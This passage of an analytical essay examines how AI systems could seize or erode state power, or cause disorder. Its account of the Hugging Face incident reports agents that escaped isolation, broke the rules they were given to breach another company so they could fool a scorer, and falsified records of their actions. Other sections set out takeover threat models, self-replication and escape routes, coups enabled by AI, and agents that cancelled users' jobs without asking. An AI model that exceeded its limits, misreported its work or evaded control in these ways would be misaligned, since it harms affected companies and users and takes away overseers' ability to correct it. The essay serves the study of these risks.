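Cotra's last step works only if governments cannot switch the systems off. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, show how civilian leaders could lose the ability to do so even if no AI wanted power. They imagine a government that has lawfully ordered a high-risk autonomous program to stop. Five AI agents manage the computing system the program ran on, and each has a narrow job, such as cyber defence. In an emergency, officials can grant four extra powers, each for a legitimate reason and with approval from a different office.

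Under normal starting conditions, no agent can defeat the stop order alone, and no single emergency power makes it possible. But five agents can form 31 groups, counting each agent alone as a group, and 10 of those groups can restart the program with all four emergency powers in force. The powers can be combined in 16 ways, counting none as a combination, and 7 of those combinations make it possible to defeat the order.

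One agent can take an action that its rules allow and create a situation in which another agent's rules allow a restart, even if the agents never conspire or communicate directly. An office that examines only one agent or one power will miss the problem. Issuing the order again may not solve it, because agents that can recreate the program may do so.

Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one invented system. They ran no code or experiments, and they do not claim that real agents behave this way or that any government has lost power as a result. Still, the analysis gives officials a good reason to review permissions together instead of one at a time. It also means that a stop order could fail without a secret plan, which was a condition in Cotra's chain. Agents would still need some common purpose to turn that failure into a seizure of power.

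### Crewed, scattered and offline

Steckler assumes for the sake of argument that an AI wants to rule, and asks how it could defeat or deter an army. It could take over the army's existing weapons, build its own, or persuade the army not to fight, for example by threatening leaders until they ordered their forces to stand down.

The existing US weapons that an AI might try to take over are spread around the world. The United States has more than 2 million troops, and about 750 bases abroad in around 80 countries and territories. Most of its equipment is in secure places, needs a crew and has no connection to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and believes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The "AI-enabled" drones now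 in service mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, and somebody still has to switch them on by hand or load them onto a catapult.

Building a separate arsenal would require automated factories or many human helpers. The older essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that an AI would not need superintelligence to win. It suggests that systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and could then win if they worked together. That might happen eventually, but extra copies of a program cannot replace a helicopter's ground crew until robots can do the crew's work.

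Scattered equipment gives less protection against deception. A pilot whose aircraft is offline can still receive a false order, or a real one from a general blackmailed by an AI. But an order to stand down works only if subordinates obey it, and many commanders in a large army could refuse.

Steckler's inventory probably understates how much damage an AI could do without using a weapon, since helicopters need fuel, spare parts and orders, and an army relies on computer networks to supply many of these. Governing a country would take much more than disrupting an army. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed in the war on Iran even with AI's help. An AI that could bomb a population might likewise find it hard to make people pay taxes and run the trains.

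Steckler still takes the danger from military AI seriously. Poorly controlled systems could cause large-scale harm well short of a takeover, and many of the precautions against that harm would also make a takeover less likely. Steckler thinks officials are more likely to listen to warnings about this nearer danger than to warnings about a takeover.

### How unlikely are many unlikely events?

Steckler concedes that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but considers a takeover improbable because so many unlikely events would have to coincide. How improbable it is depends on whether those events are independent. Let A be the agents' gaining a lasting foothold in a company, B their control of its later models, C an army's dependence on those models, and D a successful seizure of power. The chance that all four happen is

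P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

As an illustration, if the four events were independent and each had a 30 percent chance, the chance of all four happening would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent.

Now suppose there is a one in four chance that AI becomes so capable and so trusted that each event has a 90 percent chance of happening. Otherwise, each has a 10 percent chance. Averaged over both cases, the chance of each event is still 30 percent, but the chance of all four becomes

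0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 16.4 percent

which is about 20 times as high.

The real events are unlikely to be independent. A model clever enough to hide inside a company would probably also be useful enough for an army to buy. The AI's motive may also depend on its opportunities. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the classic arguments assume an AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. If success is doubtful, an AI has to weigh what it would lose by trying and failing. Steckler's obstacles therefore reduce an AI's incentive to attempt a takeover as well as its ability to succeed, and an army that removed them would increase both.

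Some connections between the events make the full chain less likely. If people discover a rogue group in one company, other companies may tighten their security and generals may cancel contracts. Steckler expects the world to become more alert to AI risks over the long time a takeover would take. Cotra is less sure that another clear warning will come, because later groups could hide better and companies could cover up what they found. Whether early failures are visible matters more than the number of steps, because each extra step gives people another chance to stop the process but offers much less protection if those failures stay hidden.

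### If armies automate over decades

Armies have often been slow to replace old technology. Steckler notes that some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. Until 2019, the computers behind US nuclear command still relied on large floppy disks of a kind that dates from the 1970s. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. If both the researchers and Steckler are right, such an AI could arrive while most weapons still need crews.

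A slow transition would also give people more time to catch a rogue group. If they had a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, the group would have a 59 percent chance of staying hidden for five years (0.9⁵) but only a 12 percent chance of staying hidden for twenty (0.9²⁰).

A rogue AI could arrive after an army has already automated. The army could spend twenty years replacing its crews with machines that behaved perfectly, then install a new model with different goals. Although replacing tanks takes decades, a software update can reach every connected vehicle in a day, so the new model might need to hide its goals for only a few months.

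By that time, several of the obstacles Steckler describes would have disappeared. The army might still be spread across hundreds of bases, but its weapons would no longer need crews, and many would need a connection to receive instructions. Steckler's argument is therefore convincing about present forces but much less so about automated ones. Automation might also meet little resistance, because each purchase would look like ordinary modernisation. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in making AI safe would breed complacency. They see the same complacency about nuclear deterrence, which many people expect to work forever because it has not failed yet.

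### People with obedient AI

A president or a company's chief executive could skip the early steps in Cotra's chain, because they already control AI systems lawfully. Some researchers consider a takeover by such a leader at least as serious a danger as a rebellious AI. Carvalho (2025) complains in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed political and economic risks.

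*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three conditions that would make a coup easier: an institution's AI workforce is loyal only to its heads, an AI has a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a few people have exclusive access to AI that is useful for a coup. In a post introducing the report, Davidson and colleagues compare such a coup to an AI takeover, because in both cases superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for the small group that controls it. They consider the two risks comparably important but say that coups get much less attention. They add that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country led in AI.

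Human soldiers and officials can refuse or delay a ruler's orders, but *Extreme power concentration* argues that AI agents could be far more loyal. Dictators have usually chosen loyal subordinates over able ones because a talented general is also well placed to lead a coup, and their governments perform badly as a result. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that AI could help a dictator watch subordinates more closely or replace them. Gunitsky also recalls a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a suspicious king merges his body with his capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but his own dreams plot against him when he falls asleep.

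Companies could become dangerous too. Cotra notes that the leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another in capability. If AI made research 20 times as fast, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed. The police and the army might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect the public from that same AI. Cotra writes that if the AI obeyed the company's chief executive instead of the lawful chain of command, double agents would in effect control the government.

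*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The pseudonymous author based the estimate on gut feeling and a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and gives wide ranges.

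Most of the risk involves heads of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that the leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent, because a government can usually see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. That reasoning is plausible as long as those means do not depend on the company's AI, but Cotra is worried about such dependence.

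The 23 percent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably obeys its controllers, so a reader who doubts either assumption would lower it. Someone who gave the first an 80 percent chance, and the second a 60 percent chance if the first holds, would get 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 11 percent. That figure leaves out coups in which the AI is not fully reliable. The estimate also cannot show that human plotters are a greater danger than misaligned AI, because it assumes that misaligned AI is no longer a problem.

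Reducing one danger can increase another. Cotra suggests that having several equally capable companies could stop any one of them from dominating, but a closer race would leave them less time to make their systems safe.

If a president used AI to carry out a coup, the AI could end up seizing power itself. The president would have to trust it with surveillance and force, because most soldiers and officials might refuse to take part. The president would also have to keep those people away from the AI, though they could otherwise notice that it had goals of its own and shut it down. If it had such goals, it would take over an army from which the president had already removed everyone likely to resist.

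## How could AI bring disorder instead of a new ruler?

An AI could make a government ineffective without an army or any wish to rule. Laws work because most people obey them and because someone can usually find and punish those who don't. If AI agents broke rules faster than police and courts could respond, a country could slide into anarchy even if its parliament still passed laws.

### Hobbes on the need for punishment

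In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people without a government are dangerous to one another even if few of them are cruel. They are roughly equal, because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. They want the same scarce things, and since nobody can tell who is about to attack, even a peaceful person has a reason to strike first. Nobody farms or builds much, because someone else may take the results. Promises don't help, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes wanted everyone to hand over the use of force to a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who broke the peace.

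AI agents could make the weak more dangerous to the strong. One person with a thousand capable agents might be able to damage a bank or a city's water supply. Hobbes expected the fear of death to make people want peace, but an agent that runs in many copies loses little when someone deletes one of them, and a court cannot put it in prison.

Enforcement could also fail through sheer numbers. To take an invented example, suppose a fraud brings in 1,000, the penalty is 20,000 and the police can solve 500 cases a year. With 5,000 frauds a year, an offender has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, so the expected penalty is

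0.10 × 20,000 = 2,000

and fraud does not pay. If agents raise the number of frauds to 50,000 and the police still solve 500, the chance falls to 1 percent and the expected penalty to 200. The balance tips at 10,000 frauds a year. Beyond that, fraud pays for anyone willing to commit it, so more people join in and the risk of getting caught falls further. But the police would have AI too, and might solve many more cases with it.

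### Hammond's narrow path

The economist Samuel Hammond argues in *AI and Leviathan*, a series of essays from 2023, that AI could upset the balance of power between state and society in either direction. It gives governments cheap surveillance, but it also gives private people abilities that courts and regulators were never designed to handle. Hammond draws on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only while state and society are about equally strong. A state that is too strong becomes despotic, and one that is too weak leaves people to feuds, warlords or rigid custom.

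Hammond illustrates this with glasses that let everyone see through clothes. People could get used to the loss of privacy, start wearing protective clothing, or ask the government to ban the glasses. A ban on something everyone already owns would need very intrusive policing. Likewise, a government might become despotic if it tried to suppress every dangerous use of AI, or lose control if it didn't try. Hammond proposes a middle way in which institutions change along with the technology, for example by using AI themselves.

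In 1988 the engineer Timothy May made a similar prediction in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, writing that encryption would transform governments' ability to tax and regulate. Encryption is now widespread, but governments still collect taxes, largely because the people who use it have homes, employers and bank accounts that officials can reach, which an AI agent without an owner would not have.

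### Agents that pay for themselves

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an AI system self-sovereign if it can obtain and spend the resources it needs to keep running, plan and act without continuing human involvement, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt when conditions change. They describe four levels of progress toward self-sovereignty.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it would take to stop it |
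|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks on a sponsor's accounts | Ending the program or cancelling the accounts |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down the computer that hosts it |
| 3 | Pay for new copies on other computers | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Change its own methods and code when platforms act against it | Cooperation between many companies and countries |

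An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue is at least equal to its operating costs, which include computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. The third depends on a race between copying and removal. If each copy produces new ones at a rate s and others remove copies at a rate r, a population that starts at N₀ grows over time t to

N(t) = N₀ × e^((s − r)t)

If ten copies began spreading at a copying rate of s = 0.3 a week and a removal rate of r = 0.2 a week, there would be about 1,800 copies after a year. If defenders doubled the removal rate to 0.4, the population would probably die out. This simple model assumes every copy can find paying work. In practice, the copies would compete for the same customers, and their income would fall.

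Fully self-sovereign agents do not yet exist, according to Qu and colleagues. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running a fairly cheap model at a dollar an hour would cost $168 that week, so the margin was thin at best. Several experimental agents already hold cryptocurrency, but most depend on selling novelty coins, and a change in one platform's rules could ruin them.

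Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, on which the best agent succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time in 2025. Anthropic has since reported, in November 2026, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. The test does not measure whether an agent can find clients, get paid and make a profit, but the quality of agents' work is much less of an obstacle than it was.

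An agent whose only goal was to cover its costs could still turn to crime. If fraud paid better than writing blog posts, an agent that adjusted its methods to raise revenue might start committing it, even if no one had planned this. It could also hire people for jobs in the physical world, since at least one website already lets agents do so.

The victims would have trouble finding anyone to sue. Courts now hold developers or users responsible for what software does. But if an agent had copied and altered itself for years, a lawyer might struggle to connect the harm to anything its developer did. Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal identity, so that a court could fine them or freeze their funds, but warn that developers might then use the agents to avoid liability themselves.

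Their replies to sceptics are less convincing about disorder. They concede that cloud companies and governments could make self-sovereign agents rarer, but argue that this would not prevent them from existing. Yet every country has burglars without its legal system collapsing. Whether enforcement breaks down depends mainly on how many such agents there are and how much harm each can do.

### The Hugging Face incident

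Agents with no income have already caused serious trouble. During a training run at OpenAI, agents were supposed to work in isolation, but on 12 May 2026 one left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May, one of them had also reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed both problems late that month, but the managers who later handled the security response did not know that the agents had a message board.

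On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and let its experiments resume on 7 July.

In these experiments, tens of thousands of agents worked on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board and asked for help. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the records with OpenAI's permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief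 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July and entered its systems early on 11 July. By 12 July they had administrator access to several clusters of servers. At about 1:30 that morning, many agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators. The investigators think an unrelated process stopped them. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

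Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models and datasets. OpenAI added that agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, taken full control of one, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used four accounts on other services. OpenAI's customers were unaffected, but the company paused part of its training work and locked away the research model.

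When Hugging Face announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, it did not know which model was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI contacted the company that day without realising that its own agents had done it. Agents were still active inside OpenAI and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and connected the two incidents. It told the public on 21 July.

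OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into another company. By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw warning signs. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An earlier version was already running elsewhere in the company, but not on these tests.

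Safety filters hindered the defenders but not the attacking agents. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

### Did the agents refuse human control?

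In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Much of the evidence supports this reading, in which the agents pursued an ordinary task much too far. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the required answers. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had found them, and they hoped Hugging Face's systems would show them how to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer, or access to it, as one of their reasons. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account,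 said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The attack can also be read as a first refusal of human control. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in each target program, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined it anyway. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, though the examples the investigators found were small tests.

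Some agents also put the group ahead of their own tasks by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help others. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without permission, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" on the board. Another proposed emailing a dataset's owner, but dropped the idea when a peer objected on ethical grounds. These agents still sought permission before acting, but they accepted it from each other.

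The first reading better explains why the agents acted as they did. They were trying to get a passing score, and they directed most of their deception at an automated scorer and at security software. The published accounts describe no agent that defied a human order to stop. Some agents declined to take part. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That change should not have had such a large effect if the models were set on escaping human authority.

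But the agents knowingly broke a rule that humans had given them, and hundreds of them cooperated to do it. This is less like a rebellion if they were only pursuing a task too far, but it is not much less worrying for a government. A regulator has the same problem whether an agent ignores orders because it rejects the regulator's authority or because it is pursuing a higher score.

Both readings warrant caution. The investigators had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also redact their text, although they reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

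### An attack without an author

After Hugging Face disclosed an attack in July, nobody could name the attacker for four days. A government might have to decide on a military response in that time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, one of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which put players in this position. RAND ran it four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time, and published the results that October.

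Fifty people, in groups of 11 to 14, played senior US officials in two-hour sessions. Seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, officials confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

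The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to deter an attempt on Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was the cause, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so if it guessed wrong in the first week, the right response might no longer work a week later.

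Players wanted to take several measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have reached, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Once they knew AI agents were to blame, players in every run wanted to strike back and to cooperate with other countries, including China. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

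The players got stuck because they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut them down selectively, or how much damage a shutdown would do. Private companies owned most of the equipment and had much of the expertise. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephones and networks they needed to coordinate. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether citizens should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half.

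RAND chose a scenario in which control had already failed, so the exercise isn't evidence of how likely that is. It shows that experienced officials lacked basic information they would need, and that uncertainty about the attacker could cause a war between two states that were both victims. The Hugging Face case suggests that even the company running the agents may be slow to supply the information officials need.

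### Bad results without rebellion

Agents can also cause harm as a group when each does roughly what its user asked. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would therefore cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

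Teams of agents gave up more safety to save money than single agents, which usually put safety first. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, software written by a team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than software written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

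The researchers traced much of the difference in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the whole system, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it if they noticed. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84 percent of the gap, but they explained the news task's results much less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what safety required. The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks forced a choice between two goals, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

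All the agents in that study worked for one client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent, which is closer to how a society would use them. In their 77 scenarios, users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In all four settings, the group did worse with separate agents than with one agent serving everybody.

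With the computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while a team whose members could talk to one another achieved 30 percent. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four to sixteen. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba instead often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking. Groups in which this happened usually scored higher overall, though it was unfair to the users whose jobs were affected.

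In the clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. When the medical facts arrived over several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded for 70 percent of patients, while the single agent succeeded for 85 percent. For most of the patients the teams failed, at least one agent on the team had all the relevant facts by the end.

AI agents can also do badly as a group because they are too alike. The 2026 paper *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* reports on groups of nine agents choosing between services that could together complete eight requests. The groups left capacity unused after their members saw the same record of past successes. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the waste because the agents no longer all made the same choice.

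Adding a lead agent, somewhat like Hobbes's sovereign, to the teams that shared a computing budget improved the results at every team size, but even a lead that could only give advice was better than none. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if someone told them all which changes mattered most. A shared rule was enough because the agents were willing to follow it. Hobbes wanted a sovereign with the force to control those who are unwilling, and an agent built to steal would have no reason to take the advice.

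### Would disorder last?

Hobbes thought subjects owe obedience to a sovereign only as long as it can protect them. People whose government could not protect their savings or their water supply would therefore look for someone who could, and Hobbes expected them to accept even a conqueror. In Hammond's terms, if a country fell out of the corridor into anarchy, the effort to restore order might push it through the corridor and into despotism.

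The Hugging Face agents are a small example of how quickly a hierarchy can form, although they organised only a project, which is far from governing a population. About ten hours after the message board began, one agent with a large computing budget started handing out work, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Other agents adopted rules for claiming tasks, vetoing proposals and, after some impersonated others, signing messages. But agents sometimes ignored requests to pause, and nobody could punish them. The attack largely died down when the agents coordinating it stopped running.

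Disorder can also last a long time. Somalia had no effective national government for about two decades after 1991, though clan elders, traders and religious courts kept order in some places. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who settles in one place has a reason to protect the people there, because they will then produce more for him to take, while a bandit who keeps moving takes everything at once. An AI agent that can move to another country's servers in minutes resembles the moving bandit, so it would gain little from keeping the peace anywhere.

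Still, agents need electricity, working networks and people or companies that pay them. Disorder severe enough to cut these off would stop the agents too, at least until machines could maintain the equipment. This makes a complete and lasting collapse less likely than a long period in which some laws, such as those on fraud and computer crime, become very hard to enforce while people still obey most others.

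The existing state has the best chance of ending such a period, because it already has police, courts and taxes. It would probably use AI to do so. In every run of the RAND exercise, some players argued that only AI could defend against attacks by AI, and wanted plans for developing it quickly during the crisis. Smith and colleagues list such plans among the preparations worth making. But a government that built its defences in a hurry would have little time to check them, and would have to give them access to the power stations, banks and communications it was trying to protect.

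## Would humans and independent AIs fight or reach a settlement?

A government that could not suppress a group of AI agents might offer them a deal instead. War destroys things that both sides want, and most disputes between states end without war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a leading theory of why states fight to examine whether humans would go to war with AIs that have roughly human abilities but conflicting goals. He concludes that much of what usually keeps rivals at peace would be missing.

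### How AIs could become a party to a war

To fight or negotiate as one side, AIs would need a way to make decisions together. Goldstein suggests they might start with strikes against companies that employ AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits all of them. They could set joint policies by online vote and use cyberattacks to punish AIs that ignored the result. Later they might pay for a police force to protect them from hostile people and rogue machines. Once that force collected taxes under threat of punishment, the AIs would have most of a government. A very large corporation that served AIs' interests could also grow powerful enough to rival a state.

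AIs could go to war with humans without having a state of their own. Most wars today are civil wars, and AIs without rights inside existing countries might fight as guerrillas, too loosely organised to govern but able to disrupt human governments. Goldstein thinks that countries with weak institutions would be the most vulnerable, and that a successful revolt in one of them could create the first AI state. Humans might also found such a state, hoping to avoid a war.

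The Hugging Face agents' teamwork is only a weak precedent for the early steps, because those agents had no funds or lasting membership, and most of them were seeking the same test answers. An AI has no obvious reason to side with other AIs over humans if the other AIs' goals differ from its own as much as human goals do.

### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders ever fight, since both sides could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing on a settlement beforehand. Suppose the forty-state league and the AI that runs its grid both want the grid's electricity. Let x be the AI's share and p the chance that it would win a war and take everything. The fighting itself would cause losses of a to the AI and h to the humans, measured as shares of the electricity.

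By fighting, the AI can expect p − a on average, so it prefers any deal in which x is larger than that. Humans can expect 1 − p − h. They prefer any deal that leaves them more, which means any deal in which x is smaller than p + h. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to a war whenever

p − a < x < p + h

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is as wide as the damage war would do to the two sides combined, so it exists as long as war does some damage. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would do each of them damage worth 0.1 of the total at stake, both prefer any AI share between 0.4 and 0.6 to war.

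A settlement that prevents a war need not be fair, and it could leave an AI with most of the power. If the AI's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, so humans would have to give up most of their electricity to keep the peace.

Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble. This is plausible for most heads of state, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception, but it is less certain for an AI. An AI that needed nine tenths of the grid to finish a task, and had no use for less, would gain nothing from an even split and might prefer a 50 percent chance of taking everything.

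The two sides must also be able to divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they usually can, because they can include money or concessions on other matters in the deal. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

### When the sides disagree about who would win

Now suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while humans put it at 0.4. If war would cost each side 0.1, the AI will not accept less than 0.6 and humans will not offer more than 0.5, so no deal satisfies both. This happens whenever the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' by more than the combined costs of war, here 0.3 against 0.2. If war would cost each side 0.2 instead, they could still agree on anything between 0.5 and 0.6.

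Fearon explains why the two sides often can't solve this problem by comparing what they know. Each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so the other discounts what it hears. Each also has secrets that lose their value once revealed. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians might have ruined it. An AI that tried to prove it could shut down a power station would have a similar problem, because engineers could then repair the flaw it had revealed.

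Goldstein expects disagreements of this kind to be unusually common between humans and AIs. As in a race between states, neither side could easily measure what AI can do. There has never been such a war to learn from, and nobody knows how well weapons designed for use against people would work against software. Humans may also be overconfident, because many assume AI will always be docile. Even an AI's owner may be badly informed, as OpenAI was during the Hugging Face attack.

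### When one side is growing stronger

Humans and an AI that agree about who would win a war may still fight if the odds are about to change. Suppose they must divide something worth 1 this year and 1 again next year, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it for both years. The AI's chance of winning is 0.2 this year but will be 0.9 next year. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

If humans fight now, they can expect

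0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5

If humans keep the peace, they can get at most everything this year, which is worth 1. Next year the AI could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it will demand at least that much and leave humans at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to humans, and they do better by attacking now.

The AI would like to prevent this, because a war this year gives it only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. A deal that gave humans 1.6 over the two years and the AI 0.4 would suit both. But the AI would have to leave humans at least 0.6 next year, when it could get more by fighting than by keeping the deal. Humans have no reason to believe it would keep the deal, because no one can enforce it.

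Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even if each side knows everything about the other. Goldstein gives the example of Israel bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. AI could produce much faster shifts because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may help to improve their successors. The AI might also expect a preventive attack and strike first.

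Some compromises would shift the balance of power between humans and an AI. Humans might want an off switch, and the AI might want permission to improve itself. Whichever side conceded would be weaker in the next negotiation, so Goldstein thinks these disputes would be among the hardest to settle.

Mutual fear can have the same effect if attacking first is a large advantage. Suppose an AI would have a 65% chance of winning if it attacked first, but only 35% if humans did. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting, the AI would hold back only if a settlement gave it more than 55%, and humans would hold back only if it gave the AI less than 45%, so no settlement would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars by itself. Europe's leaders believed strongly in striking first in 1914, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then.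 Cyberattacks might be different because they depend more on surprise. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would deliberately try to eliminate humans because it saw them as a threat.

### Keeping a war limited

Enemies often fight without doing all the damage they could. They may spare cities or leave poison gas unused, because each expects the other to do the same. Goldstein represents the choice with these payoffs:

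| | AI fights a limited war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a limited war | 0.4 each | Humans 0, AI 0.3 |
| Humans fight a total war | Humans 0.3, AI 0 | 0.1 each |

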